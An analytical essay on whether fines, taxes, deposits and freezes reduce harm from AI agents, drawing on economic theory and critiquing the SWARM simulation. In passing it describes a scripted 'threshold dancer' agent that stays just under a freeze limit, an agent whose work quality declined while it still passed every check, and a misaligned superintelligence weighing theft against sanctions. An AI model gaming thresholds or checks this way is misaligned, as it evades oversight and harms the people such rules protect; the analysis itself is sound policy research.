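# Does making misbehaviour unprofitable for AI agents reduce harm?

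## What it means to penalise an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as buying goods or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes an early consumer agent, released by OpenAI in January 2025, that typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries and book flights. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogue 30 prominent agents, including only systems that can work with limited oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change their surroundings through software tools, and cope with vague instructions. They also note that an agent can do damage directly, for instance by hacking a website, whereas a chatbot often does damage through a person who acts on what it wrote.

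An agent usually involves at least two parties. The developer trained the underlying model, and the operator is the person or firm that deploys the agent and gains from its work. These are often different companies, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined use models from just three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). For example, a shop that uses such an agent for purchasing is an operator but played no part in training the model.

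A penalty, or sanction, is a loss that somebody imposes because an agent or its operator broke a rule. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), which asks how the law against cartels might apply to AI, defines the purpose of sanctions as making the expected payoff from breaking a rule lower than the payoff from obeying it. A penalty that does this makes misbehaviour unprofitable, but showing that it also reduces harm to other people takes much more evidence.

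### Where a penalty can act

Developers can penalise a model during training. In much of this training, the model tries something, a program scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A penalty here is a lower score. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which simulated platforms learned to set prices and reliably learned to keep them high together. When the experimenters added a penalty for pricing above the market average, the collusion shrank, and with a large enough penalty it almost vanished. This kind of penalty changes what the finished system tends to do, without any payment or threat.

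A running agent encounters penalties as information instead. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave language models the role of a company's purchasing assistant and put an environmental regulation in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before any user speaks to it. Some versions of the prompt also included the size of the fine and roughly how likely an audit was. Nobody actually fined the assistant, so the fine could affect its choices only through what the prompt said about it.

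Penalties on access restrict what an agent can do next without changing its model or instructions. According to Idowu and colleagues, a platform can cut off an agent's tools or its channels to other agents, limit it to low-value transactions under closer scrutiny, suspend it, or ban it permanently. Deposits are also penalties on access because they are a condition of entry. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) built SWARM, a simulated economy of interacting agents, for *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*. Under one of the available rules, agents must put down a minimum stake before they can take part, and they lose a share of it if they commit a violation.

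Finally, courts and regulators can take money from the operator or developer through fines or damages. A tax on harmful conduct is similar, although strictly it is a price, and a firm can owe it without breaking any rule. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a firm may treat such a tax as a cost of doing business, continue the harmful practice, and put its effort into reducing the tax bill.

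The four places connect only through somebody's decision. A fine on a company does not by itself affect an agent that is already running. It changes the agent's conduct if the company responds by retraining the model, rewriting the instructions, narrowing the agent's permissions or switching it off.

### Becker's rational offender

The usual starting point for thinking about penalties is the economist Gary Becker's model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker treated crime as an ordinary choice instead of explaining offenders by their character or upbringing. In his model, a person commits an offence if the expected utility is greater than what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. In economics, "utility" means how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it.

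Let Y be the offender's income from the offence, including any satisfaction it brings, F the punishment expressed in money, and p the probability of suffering it. The offender keeps Y if nobody catches them and is left with Y − F if somebody does, so the expected utility is

EU = p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

If the offender is indifferent to risk, and so values a gamble at its average payout, this reduces to Y − pF. If g is the gain over the best lawful alternative, the offender breaks the law when g exceeds pF, the expected penalty. Raising p or F makes the offence less attractive, which reduces the total number of offences, which Becker called the supply of offences. That number also depends on other things, such as what people could earn lawfully and how willing they are to break the law.

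The purchasing experiment gives the rule some concrete numbers. The regulation required suppliers with a certificate in environmental management. The cheapest supplier without one charged $2,800 and the cheapest with one charged $5,200, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. Okamoto and colleagues described three strengths of enforcement. Dividing the saving by the fine gives the probability of punishment at which a risk-neutral buyer would be indifferent:

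| Audit, as the prompt described it | Fine (F) | Break-even probability (g ÷ F) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | $2,400 | 100% |
| Possible | $4,800 | 50% |
| Likely | $7,200 | 33% |

In the first row even certain punishment would only cancel the saving, so with an unlikely audit Becker's buyer violates. In the third row an audit that deserves the word "likely" makes violation a clear loss. The middle row is close to a toss-up, as the experimenters intended. (If anything these figures flatter the penalties, because the uncertified suppliers also delivered sooner and offered better quality, so the true gain from violating was somewhat more than $2,400.)

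The calculation doesn't depend on the decision-maker being human, which is much of its appeal for AI, but it does require an agent that compares the gain from misbehaving (g) with the expected penalty (pF) and acts on the result. Kolt doubts that incentives and enforcement designed for people will work on systems whose decisions nobody can readily interpret. A simpler objection is that an AI agent may not value money at all.

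### The agent's account and everyone else's

Harm means the total loss to everyone other than the agent and its operator. Economists call such a loss an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction that caused it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a single purchase by an agent changes a rival's revenue, a manufacturer's cash and, where the goods are safety-critical, the danger to workers. None of these people had any say in delegating the purchase to an agent. Internalising the harm means making the agent or its operator bear the loss.

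A violation is unprofitable when the violator's gain, g, is less than the expected penalty, pF. Neither term includes the victims' losses. Suppose a seller's agent posts false reviews, each of which earns the seller $100 and costs buyers $300 in total. The review site catches one in four and fines the seller $600 for each one it catches, so the expected penalty is $150 and the seller loses an average of $50 per review. False reviews on this site are therefore unprofitable, but the effect on buyers depends on how the seller responds. If the seller notices the loss and stops, buyers save $300 for every review that is not posted. If the seller never checks the figures, the agent keeps posting and buyers lose as much as before, because the fines don't go to them. The seller may also move the agent to a site with no inspectors, where false reviews are profitable again and harm different buyers.

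Becker's own mathematics keeps the two accounts apart. Besides the offender's choice he wrote down what society loses from crime, in a formula with three terms:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × F × O.

Here O is the number of offences, D the net damage they do, and C the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of the punishments, and b depends on the kind of punishment. For prison, b is above one, since the prisoner suffers and the public pays for the guards. For fines, Becker set b at zero, apart from the expense of collection, because someone else receives what the offender loses. Such a payment, called a transfer, does not change how much harm anyone did.

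If b = 0, the last term of the formula disappears, and the size of the fine affects society's loss only through O, the number of offences. Raising the fine tenfold doesn't change the loss if the number of offences stays the same. This is the theoretical version of a result that Aiersilan and Savitt found in simulation, where charging agents for the harm they did eliminated the gains from their dealings and left the measured harm unchanged.

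Harm as defined above is the quantity Becker labelled H, which counts only the harm to others. His D subtracts the offender's gain from H, so an offence can count as a benefit to society if the offender gains more than the victim loses. H is the right measure for asking whether victims are better off.

### How penalties change what happens

Deterrence is refraining from a violation because of the penalty expected for it. Criminologists distinguish specific deterrence, which comes from having been punished oneself, from general deterrence, which comes from seeing or knowing that others are punished. An AI agent that begins every task with no record of the last one cannot remember a fine, so specific deterrence would have to work on its operator or through retraining. General deterrence is easier to picture for AI agents because it needs only information. Okamoto and colleagues tested for it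 by telling some of their purchasing assistants that a fellow agent had received a fine, and others that one had escaped an audit.

Incapacitation prevents violations by removing the ability to commit them, whatever the agent wants or expects. Becker noted that replacing fines with imprisonment would reduce offences at least for a while, because prisoners cannot commit them while locked up. Revoking an AI agent's access to a payment system works the same way, so the objection that agents may not care about money does not apply.

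Displacement and replacement can offset these two effects. Displacement occurs when violations shift to other places, times, methods or victims, offsetting some or all of the fall where enforcement applies. The seller who moved to an unpoliced site is an example. Becker's model allows for this, since the number of offences of one kind depends partly on the penalties for the others. Replacement is the corresponding problem for incapacitation. It occurs when another agent, a copy, or the same agent under a new identity takes over the harmful activity. A human offender's successor has to be found and persuaded, but Idowu and colleagues observe that developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. They add that a developer facing a sanction on a model could release a version with slightly altered parameters and a clean reputation.

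### The argument in four premises

Some papers argue that penalties can deter AI agents. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) holds that sanctions change the expected cost of a violation, so forward-looking agents, especially AI systems, will avoid conduct that accumulates penalties, even when the first ones are light. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that credible sanctions would make even a misaligned superintelligence obey the law. In its example, a superintelligent AI whose aims conflict with ours wants zinc that belongs to humans. The AI would most like to steal the zinc unpunished, but it would rather trade for it than steal it and suffer a government sanction. Humans will impose the sanction if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating the theft. The AI can foresee this, so it trades. If imposing the sanction would leave them worse off, the threat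 is not credible and the AI steals.

The reasoning is sound given the set-up, but the set-up is generous. The AI that steals is the same party that suffers the sanction. It ranks its outcomes and looks ahead. Its alternative to theft is a trade that leaves nobody worse off, and there is no second AI waiting to take the zinc if the first is kept from it. Outside the model each of these has to be established, and they make up the argument that penalties reduce harm:

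1. The penalty reaches a party able to change the behaviour.
2. That party responds to it.
3. The response lowers total harm.
4. Removed agents are not replaced.

The first premise is in doubt whenever several companies build and run an agent together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes responsibility for managing the risks of agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, none of which can ensure alone that an agent is safe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also points out that liability can make an actor bear the cost of a harm only if someone can trace the harm to that actor.

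The second premise applies Becker's to whoever the penalty reaches, which may be an operator reading a balance sheet, a model in training, or an agent reading its instructions. These differ so much that evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Under the third premise, counting violations can mislead. Becker measured criminal activity by the number of offences and assumed that harm rises with it. But an AI agent can repeat a single fault many times before anyone checks, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes how far an error spreads in the expected harm, along with the chance of failure, what is exposed to it and how much authority the agent has. A penalty that prevents many small violations but misses one that spreads could reduce the number of violations while doing very little to reduce harm.

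The fourth premise applies to bans, suspensions and any penalty heavy enough to make an agent leave. Even if the other premises all hold for the agent that leaves, total harm will not fall if a successor continues the same work.

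## When a charge changes payoffs but not harm

In this example, 100 sales agents can each make one misleading claim to one customer. The claim gains the agent 10 and costs the customer 40. The agent and its operator count as one party, so it doesn't matter which of them keeps the money. Inspectors catch one misleading claim in five (p = 0.2) and fine the agent F = 60 for each one caught. The expected penalty is 12, so each claim loses the agent 2 on average.

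As with the false reviews, the effect on customers depends on how the agents respond. The table compares expected totals in three cases. Its last row sums the totals for the agents, the customers and the public purse, which receives the fines.

| | No penalty | Penalty, no agent responds | Penalty, 70 agents stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Agents' gain from the claims | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
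| Expected fines | 0 | 1,200 | 360 |
| Agents' result after fines | +1,000 | −200 | −60 |
| Harm to customers | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Everyone together | −3,000 | −3,000 | −900 |

In the middle column the agents lose 200 between them, and the customers lose 4,000, the same as when lying was free. The total for everyone is also the same, because the fines cancel out. In the last column customers are 2,800 better off, entirely because the agents made 70 fewer claims.

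Revenue from fines would be a bad measure of success here because it is highest when the penalty fails completely. It drops to 360 when most agents stop, and would be zero if all of them did.

Passing the fines on to customers would help somewhat. The 20 customers whose cases inspectors caught would each get 60 for a loss of 40, and the other 80 would get nothing. In total, customers would get 1,200 for losses of 4,000. Paying this compensation may well be fair, but the agents would still mislead the same 100 people.

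### What a charge has to move

Total harm is the product of three numbers:

H = N × m × h.

N is the number of acts, m is the share of them that are harmful, and h is the average harm per harmful act. In the example, N is 100, m is 1 and h is 40. The formula doesn't include p or F, so a penalty can lower harm only by changing N, m or h.

The sales agents could lower any of these three quantities. They could make fewer pitches, which lowers N, tell the truth in more of their pitches, which lowers m, or exaggerate less, so that each misleading claim costs the customer less than 40. The 70 agents that stopped might have switched to honest selling (m falls to 0.3) or shut down (N falls to 30). Harm is 1,200 either way, although customers who wanted an honest sales pitch would prefer that the agents switched to honest selling.

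Harm is the product of the three numbers, so a rise in one can offset a fall in another. Suppose the share of misleading pitches falls to 30%, but operators increase the number of pitches from 100 to 250. Harm is then 250 × 0.3 × 40 = 3,000, so the violation rate has fallen by 70% but harm by only 25%. Larger violations can have the same effect. A flat fine of 60 is the same for a small lie as for a big one, so an agent that is going to lie anyway has reason to tell the more profitable lie. If the number of pitches stays at 100 but the 30 misleading ones cost customers 100 each, harm is again 3,000.

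### Pigou's tax

The standard economic case for charging people for the harm they do comes from Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou observed that industrialists are generally interested in the private return on their operations, not the social return. Where the two differ, industrialists acting in their own interest put resources in the wrong places. A Pigouvian tax closes the gap by charging for each harmful act an amount equal to the harm it does to others.

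For the sales agents, that means a charge of 40 per misleading claim. The fine in the example is much weaker, even though it makes lying unprofitable. Its expected penalty of 12 is enough to stop a claim that gains the agent 10, but not one that gains the agent 20, which can cost the customer just as much. If inspectors catch only one claim in five, the fine has to be 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200 to bring the expected penalty up to 40. The economists Polinsky and Shavell give the general rule that the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, plus the cost of imposing the fine. If imposing each fine costs 10, the fine becomes 210.

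Even a correct Pigouvian charge allows some harm. An agent that gains 50 from a claim will pay a charge of 40 and carry on. Economists would count this as a net gain of 10, but the customer is still 40 worse off.

The tax creates a benefit only by getting agents to stop misbehaving, because the payment itself is just a transfer. If every agent stops, the total for everyone rises from −3,000 to zero, which is the 4,000 in harm avoided less the 1,000 in gains that the agents give up. If the agents don't respond to the tax, customers are no better off than they would be without it, even if the tax is calculated perfectly.

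### How the SWARM simulation works

SWARM, the simulated economy that Aiersilan and Savitt built, comes close to being an experiment on that last case. Its agents propose deals to one another over 20 rounds of 15 steps each. Every deal is in truth either beneficial or harmful, but nobody can observe which, so the program estimates it from four signals. Progress on the task gets a weight of 0.4. The amount of rework, the number of failed checks and the other party's engagement get 0.2 each. Together they give a score v between −1 and +1, which the program turns into a probability that the deal is beneficial:

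q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2v)).

(The paper writes this probability as p. It is q here because p already stands for the chance of punishment.)

The two parties share an expected surplus S, and people outside the deal suffer an expected harm E:

S = q × s⁺ − (1 − q) × s⁻

E = (1 − q) × h.

Here s⁺ is what a beneficial deal is worth to the parties, s⁻ is what a harmful one costs them, and h is what a harmful one costs everyone else. The payoffs to the proposer (a) and the other party (b) are then

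π_a = θS − τ − c_a − ρ_a E + w r_a

π_b = (1 − θ)S + τ − c_b − ρ_b E + w r_b.

The proposer's share of the surplus, θ, is one half in every scenario. τ is a payment from the proposer to the other party, c covers taxes, audit penalties and similar costs, and r is reputation, which counts towards the payoff with weight w. ρ, the Pigouvian part, is the fraction of the outside harm that each party must pay for.

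In the baseline scenario, s⁺ is 2, s⁻ is 1 and h is 2. Ignoring taxes and reputation, a deal with q = 0.6 has a surplus of 0.8 and an expected harm of 0.8. With ρ at 0, each party gains 0.4 and outsiders lose 0.8. With ρ at 0.5, each party pays 0.4 and gains nothing, which is the right incentive because the deal creates no value overall. With ρ at 1, each party pays 0.8, so together they pay twice the expected harm.

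Aiersilan and Savitt measure safety by "toxicity", the average of 1 − q over the deals that agents accept. In the terms used above this is m, the share of acts that are harmful. It is not total harm, and it would not register a fall in the number of deals. The scale is also narrower than it looks. Since v cannot go above 1, q cannot go above 0.88, and toxicity cannot fall below 0.12 however well everybody behaves. Honest agents have an average q of about 0.74, so even they score around 0.26. (The same appendix gives adversarial agents an average q of 0.098, which is lower than the formula allows, so these averages deserve some caution.)

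The agents in the main experiments are scripts. An honest agent draws its task progress from a bell curve centred on 0.8, and an opportunistic agent draws from a wider curve centred on 0.4. A deceptive agent makes almost no progress but inflates the engagement signal. An adversarial agent tries to do as much harm as possible. Aiersilan and Savitt ran each setting five times, with a different random seed each time.

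### Charging the agents for the harm

In the central experiment, ρ rose from zero to one in six steps. The last column below shows how much welfare fell per 0.1 increase in ρ from the row above.

| Share of harm each party pays for (ρ) | Toxicity | Welfare | Fall per 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3150 | 262.14 | |
| 0.1 | 0.3150 | 229.18 | 32.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.3150 | 163.24 | 32.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.3150 | 97.32 | 32.96 |
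| 0.7 | 0.3150 | 31.38 | 32.97 |
| 1.0 | 0.3150 | −67.51 | 32.96 |

Toxicity is the same to four decimal places in every row, as is its standard deviation across the seeds (0.0062), and welfare falls linearly as the charge rises. If the agents had made even slightly different deals in response to the charge, these figures would vary irregularly, so the simulation must have run the same deals six times and changed only the amount it charged. The spread of welfare across the seeds also changes from row to row as it would if the same five runs were charged different amounts.

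This follows from the payoff equations, which subtract the charge after the deal has happened, so it has no effect on what the scripts do. Aiersilan and Savitt list among the study's limitations that the agents treat taxes, freezes and audits as accounting entries and cannot adapt their conduct. The study's design therefore nearly guarantees the result. It shows that a charge can take any amount of money from agents without reducing harm, but not how often that happens with agents that can respond.

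The fall in total welfare that the abstract reports, from +262 to −67, is also a poorer measure of the losses from charging than it seems. "Welfare" here means the agents' combined payoff. The payment τ is subtracted from one party's payoff and added to the other's, so it cancels out. The charge for harm is only subtracted. Neither a treasury nor the victims receive it, so the money disappears from the total. The total includes harm to outsiders only to the extent that agents pay for it.

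If both parties pay the same ρ, the fall of about 330 between the first row and the last is twice the harm, so the harm is about 165. Subtracting it from the agents' 262 leaves 97, which is the value of the whole economy once outsiders count. That value is the same in every row, because each further charge only moves money to whoever collects it. It also matches the simulation's figure at ρ = 0.5, where the two halves add up to the full harm. The published figure falls because it leaves out the victims' losses at ρ = 0 and counts them twice at ρ = 1.

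Whether both parties pay the full ρ matters here, and two pieces of evidence indicate that they do. First, with a toxicity of 0.315 and h at 2, the average deal does 0.63 of harm, so a total of 165 implies about 262 deals. Those deals would produce a surplus of about 276, reasonably close to the reported 262. If the parties split a single charge, there would have to be twice as many deals, and their surplus would be far too large. Second, the SWARM project page describes ρ of 0.5 or more as "full externality pricing".

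That page also reports that populations with only 20% honest agents reached 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones. This odd result has the same explanation. Measured welfare leaves out harm that nobody has to pay for, so a dishonest economy looks richer than it is. The developers call this a measurement artefact and note that it disappears once ρ reaches 0.5.

So the paper's conclusion that full internalisation makes the economy unsustainable doesn't follow. When the harm is charged once, the agents still come out 97 ahead. When it is charged twice, they make a loss, but the scripted agents oddly go on trading until the simulation ends. Few real operators would keep trading at a loss. Many would switch the agent off, and total harm would fall because N had fallen, even if no agent behaved any better.

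### Taxes, audits, reputation and freezes

Aiersilan and Savitt varied four other rules one at a time. These runs use the same agents and payoffs as the study's "strict governance" scenario, so the results are directly comparable.

| Rule | Change in setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on transactions | 0% to 30% | 0.2936 to 0.3131 | 136 to 72 |
| Chance of an audit | 0% to 50% | 0.2985 to 0.2998 | 112 to 107 |
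| Reputation kept each round | 70% to 100% | 0.3032 to 0.2922 | 108 to 118 |
| Freeze threshold | 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.3265 to 0.2996 | 147 to 109 |
| Freeze threshold | 0.35 to 0.20 | 0.2996 to 0.3347 | 109 to 38 |

The transaction tax nearly halved welfare and made toxicity slightly worse. The paper calls it a Pigouvian tax, but Pigou's tax is proportional to harm, while this one is proportional to the payment between the two parties. Harmless and damaging deals of the same size are taxed equally, so there is no reason to expect the tax to favour harmless ones, whether or not the agents can adapt. The paper also describes the lost welfare as pure deadweight loss, meaning value that nobody gets, but part of it is presumably tax revenue, which again has no recipient in the equations. Unlike the charge for harm, though, the tax does not produce a straight line, so it must have changed which deals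 took place as well as how much tax was due on them.

Audits had almost no effect on toxicity, but these runs don't test deterrence. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that the deterrent effect may already be saturated at low audit rates, or that the penalties were too small. Saturation can't explain the result, because toxicity was just as low when the chance of an audit was zero. Larger penalties wouldn't have helped either, as long as the scripts didn't respond to penalties.

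The best setting for reputation let agents keep all of it from round to round. When reputation fades quickly, agents have less information for choosing whom to deal with. This is a more likely explanation than the paper's, which is that wiping out past reputation demotivates cooperative agents, because the agents are scripts and have no motivation. Some of the extra welfare also arises because reputation counts directly towards payoffs.

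Unlike a charge, a freeze can change the mix of deals even when every agent follows a script, because it removes agents from the platform. When an agent's running toxicity goes over a threshold, the platform shuts it out for a set number of rounds. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by about 8% and welfare by about 26%.

Tightening the threshold further, to 0.20, pushed toxicity back up and cut welfare by almost two thirds. This is probably because honest agents score about 0.26 on this measure, so a threshold of 0.20 catches them too. In the simulation this counts as a calibration problem, but any platform would face it if its measure of harm were noisy enough to make good agents look mildly bad.

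Agents can also adjust their conduct to stay just within a threshold, as one of the scripts, the "threshold dancer", does with the freeze limit. An economy of two honest agents, three cautious ones and three threshold dancers had the highest welfare of any scenario (355) and a toxicity of 0.353, but it failed the study's success criteria on every seed. The reasoning behind the scenario is sound, because an agent that holds its toxicity at 0.34 under a limit of 0.35 can make 1,000 deals, cause 680 units of harm at h = 2, and never trigger a freeze.

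However, the simulation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The paper's discussion places the dancers just below a freeze threshold of about 0.35, but its table of scenarios lists a threshold of 0.80 for this one, far above the average toxicity of 0.353. The scenario also has its own mix of agents, so its high toxicity could come from that mix rather than from agents exploiting the rule.

### Did strict governance cost 40% and achieve nothing?

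The study's best-known claim is that strict governance reduced welfare by over 40% without improving safety. This claim is based on comparing a baseline scenario without rules to a strict one with all of these rules at once. Toxicity was 0.300 in both, but welfare was 40.2% lower under strict governance (108.50, compared with 181.38 in the baseline).

But the two scenarios differ in much more than their rules:

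| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic agents | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial agents | 0 | 1 |
| Value of a beneficial deal to the parties (s⁺) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Cost of a harmful deal to the parties (s⁻) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Harm to outsiders from a harmful deal (h) | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The strict scenario has an extra opportunist and an agent whose only purpose is to do damage, and these two could account for some of the missing welfare. Measuring how much the rules themselves reduce welfare would require running the same seven agents with and without the rules, and the paper reports no such run. The closest evidence comes from experiments that change one rule at a time in the strict scenario. Removing the tax raises welfare by 25%, relaxing the freeze threshold to 0.80 raises it by 35%, and removing audits raises it by 3%. These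 effects may overlap, so they can't be added up, but they suggest that the rules reduced welfare substantially, at least by a measure that excludes the revenue.

The other half of the claim, that safety didn't improve, looks wrong. Strict governance matched the baseline's toxicity with a worse set of agents. When Aiersilan and Savitt relaxed the freeze for those same agents, toxicity rose to 0.327, so the average deal was safer under strict governance than under the relaxed freeze.

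Total harm may have fallen by more than this, because the strict scenario had considerably fewer deals than the baseline and toxicity is an average that ignores the number of deals. The gap between average and total harm is widest in the study's "adversarial red team" scenario, where trade stopped after an early phase of exploitation. Its toxicity was 0.308, close to the baseline's 0.300, but the later rounds had no deals, so they produced no harm and no benefit. The shutdown therefore protected people by limiting total harm. Toxicity doesn't measure that protection or whether it was worth the lost trade.

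### When something in the system can adapt

In a companion experiment, Aiersilan and Savitt combined the charge for harm with an adaptive acceptance threshold, so the standard a deal had to meet before an agent would accept it could change during the run. Toxicity fell by 34% and welfare rose by 137%, and the combination did better than fixed thresholds. They conclude that the collapse in the main experiment happened because the agents couldn't adapt, and that charging for harm doesn't inherently cause it.

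This is the most encouraging result in the study, but the charge may have had little to do with it. A rule that rejects bad deals makes the remaining deals better on average, even if nobody pays anything and no agent changes its conduct. Separating the effect of the charge from that of the adaptive rule would take four sets of runs: with neither, with each alone, and with both. The main experiment tested the charge alone, in a somewhat different set-up, and it had no effect. The paper doesn't report the most important comparison, which is the adaptive rule alone.

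The charge could have reduced harm if agents had accepted any deal on which they expected at least to break even. With the baseline payoffs and no charge, the parties break even when q is 0.33, so they would accept deals that are twice as likely to be harmful as beneficial. With ρ at 0.5, they break even at 0.6, the point where a deal's value to the parties starts to exceed its harm to everyone else. The charge would then screen out the right deals, as Pigou intended. At ρ = 1, the break-even point rises to 0.71, and agents would start refusing some deals that are good for everyone taken together. But the charge has these effects only if agents decide based on payoffs after the charge. A rule based only on the quality of recent deals would work equally well without it.

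The paper's own description somewhat supports the second possibility. According to the paper, welfare recovered because learning agents improved the quality of their work when others rejected them, and these agents did better than non-adaptive agents at every level of ρ. If that includes ρ = 0, the improvement did not require the charge. The learning agents were responding to lost business, which is itself an effective penalty because it follows every rejected deal and needs no inspector. It also has an advantage over a charge in reducing total harm, because each rejected deal lowers N as well as m, provided that the rejected agent doesn't take the deal to somebody less careful.

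The remaining companion runs used language models instead of scripts, and Aiersilan and Savitt take them as evidence that the framework applies to language models without modification. In one, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model made 305 proposals, eight times as many as the scripted agents, with an average q of 0.75. In another, hostile instructions to two versions of Claude 3.5 produced no statistically significant worsening over 54 episodes. In a market with deceptive traders, GPT-4o mini rejected about 73 of 80 possible trades. All of these models are small or now old.

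The runs show that the program can score language models' deals and bill the models. None of the runs varied the charge to test whether the models behaved differently, so they don't fill the gap in the main experiment. GPT-4o mini's refusals probably limited harm by keeping N close to zero, but it was reacting to the other traders, not to a penalty.

Two of the companion results also raise doubts about charging agents for measured toxicity. Agents with explicit instructions to be safe scored slightly worse than others because the scoring program counted their cautious language as a lack of cooperation. A charge tied to that score would have been highest for the careful agents. Another simulated agent cut its costs by 98% over 579 interactions while the quality of its work declined, yet it still passed every pass-or-fail check. SWARM's continuous measures detected the decline, but a fine for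 failing a check would never have applied to this agent.

A script is the extreme case of an agent that doesn't respond to a charge, but some evidence suggests that language models do respond. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a study of simulated online commerce, found that external enforcement changed how the agents reasoned about strategy as well as what they could do.

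## Who bears the penalty, and whether they can prevent the harm

The sales-agent example counted the agent and its operator as one party, so a fine on either was a fine on both. In practice, a misleading claim can have several sources. The developer may have trained the model to persuade even when that made it less accurate, the operator may have told it to close every sale, or the platform may have let it trade without checks. A fine protects customers only if the party that pays it can prevent or reduce such claims.

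### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers and economists call this party the least-cost avoider. Suppose each misleading claim costs a customer 40. The developer can prevent it by retraining the model, at a cost of 1 per claim. The operator can prevent it by having staff check each pitch, which costs 6, and customers can protect themselves by doing their own research, which costs 15. Any of these precautions is worth taking, but charging the developer 40 per claim would lead the developer to retrain the model, which prevents the harm for a sixth of what the operator would spend.

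Now suppose the charge falls on the company that processes the payment and never sees the pitch. It can't prevent the claim however much it spends, so the 40 it pays is only a transfer, and the customer still loses 40.

A misdirected charge can still do some good if the party that receives it can put pressure on whoever is able to prevent the harm. Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people who can bargain easily will tend to find the least expensive solution, whoever is liable at first. The payment company could drop sellers that attract many fines. An operator could demand that the developer cover its fines, or switch to another model. But a small shop has little hope of renegotiating its contract with a large AI company, so its realistic options are to pay the fines or give up the agent.

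Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in 1972 to put liability on the party in the best position to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. With AI agents, different parties often have the knowledge and the control. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user can switch the agent off, but may never have considered which sales tactics it will try or whether it will delegate work to other agents. The developer knows more about how the model tends to behave, but nothing about the user's business.

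### When the violator has too little to lose

Even the right party may be unable to pay. Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the harm it might have to pay for. It can't lose more than it has, so a liability larger than its assets deters it no more than losing everything would.

For the sales agents, the expected penalty was 12 (a one-in-five chance of a fine of 60), which outweighed the gain of 10. But if an agent has only a deposit of 40 and nobody else is liable, it can lose at most 40. The expected penalty is then 0.2 × 40 = 8, so each misleading claim makes an average profit of 2. Raising the fine to 200, which is meant to make agents pay for the full harm on average, changes nothing because 160 of it can't be collected. The deposit would have to exceed 50 to make these claims unprofitable, and reach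 200 to make the agent pay for the full harm on average.

The liability rule also affects whether an operator takes precautions. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and cuts the chance of a loss of 1,000 from 2% to 1%. It reduces expected harm by 10, so it is worthwhile. Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm however careful it was. If it has assets of only 300, the precaution saves it 1% of 300, or 3, so it doesn't take it. Under a negligence rule, a careful operator owes nothing, so the same precaution removes a 2% chance of losing 300. That is worth 6, so the operator takes it. In this example, an operator needs assets above 500 to have reason to take the precaution under strict liability, but only above 250 under negligence. However, a negligence rule requires a court to decide what a careful operator would have done, and there is little settled practice to judge by.

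One remedy is to make operators liable for harm their agents cause, as employers often are for their employees. Operators usually have more to lose than a deposit, and they choose the agent's instructions and permissions. But they can arrange to have very little to lose. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (New York, 1966), a pedestrian was hit by a taxi whose owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum legal insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court refused to hold the owner personally liable on the facts as pleaded. An operator could divide its agents among companies in the same way.

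Compulsory insurance gives victims someone to claim from who can pay. It can also improve conduct if the insurer can see how an operator runs its agents and charges careful operators less. If everyone pays the same premium, a violation costs the operator nothing extra, so insurance removes whatever deterrence came from the risk to the operator's own assets. Insurers also generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and they struggle to cover many losses at once. Most agents run on a few model families, so a single flaw could lead to simultaneous claims against thousands of operators.

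If an agent forfeits a deposit on proof of a violation, the platform has no trouble collecting the penalty because it already holds the money. But one deposit may have to cover many violations. An agent with a deposit of 200 that makes a single misleading claim faces an expected loss of 40. If it makes 100 claims before the inspectors report back, it gains 1,000 and loses the 200 only once. The deposit therefore has to grow with the amount of business an agent can do between checks, or the platform has to limit that business. Large deposits also burden honest operators. If inspectors wrongly condemn 2% of honest pitches, a deposit of 200 costs an honest agent an average of 4 per pitch, and some operators couldn't raise the money at all.

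### Making the agent itself liable

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that holding humans and their companies liable won't be enough, and that the law should also be able to penalise AI agents directly. They compare an agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. Holding Wal-Mart liable makes sense if a manager ordered the killing or hired the employee carelessly. But often only the employee knew of the plan, and the employee could have prevented the murder simply by not committing it, which makes the employee the "least-cost avoider" in Calabresi's terms. Agents are in a similar position when they make decisions that no human reviews, and reviewing every decision would defeat the purpose of delegating.

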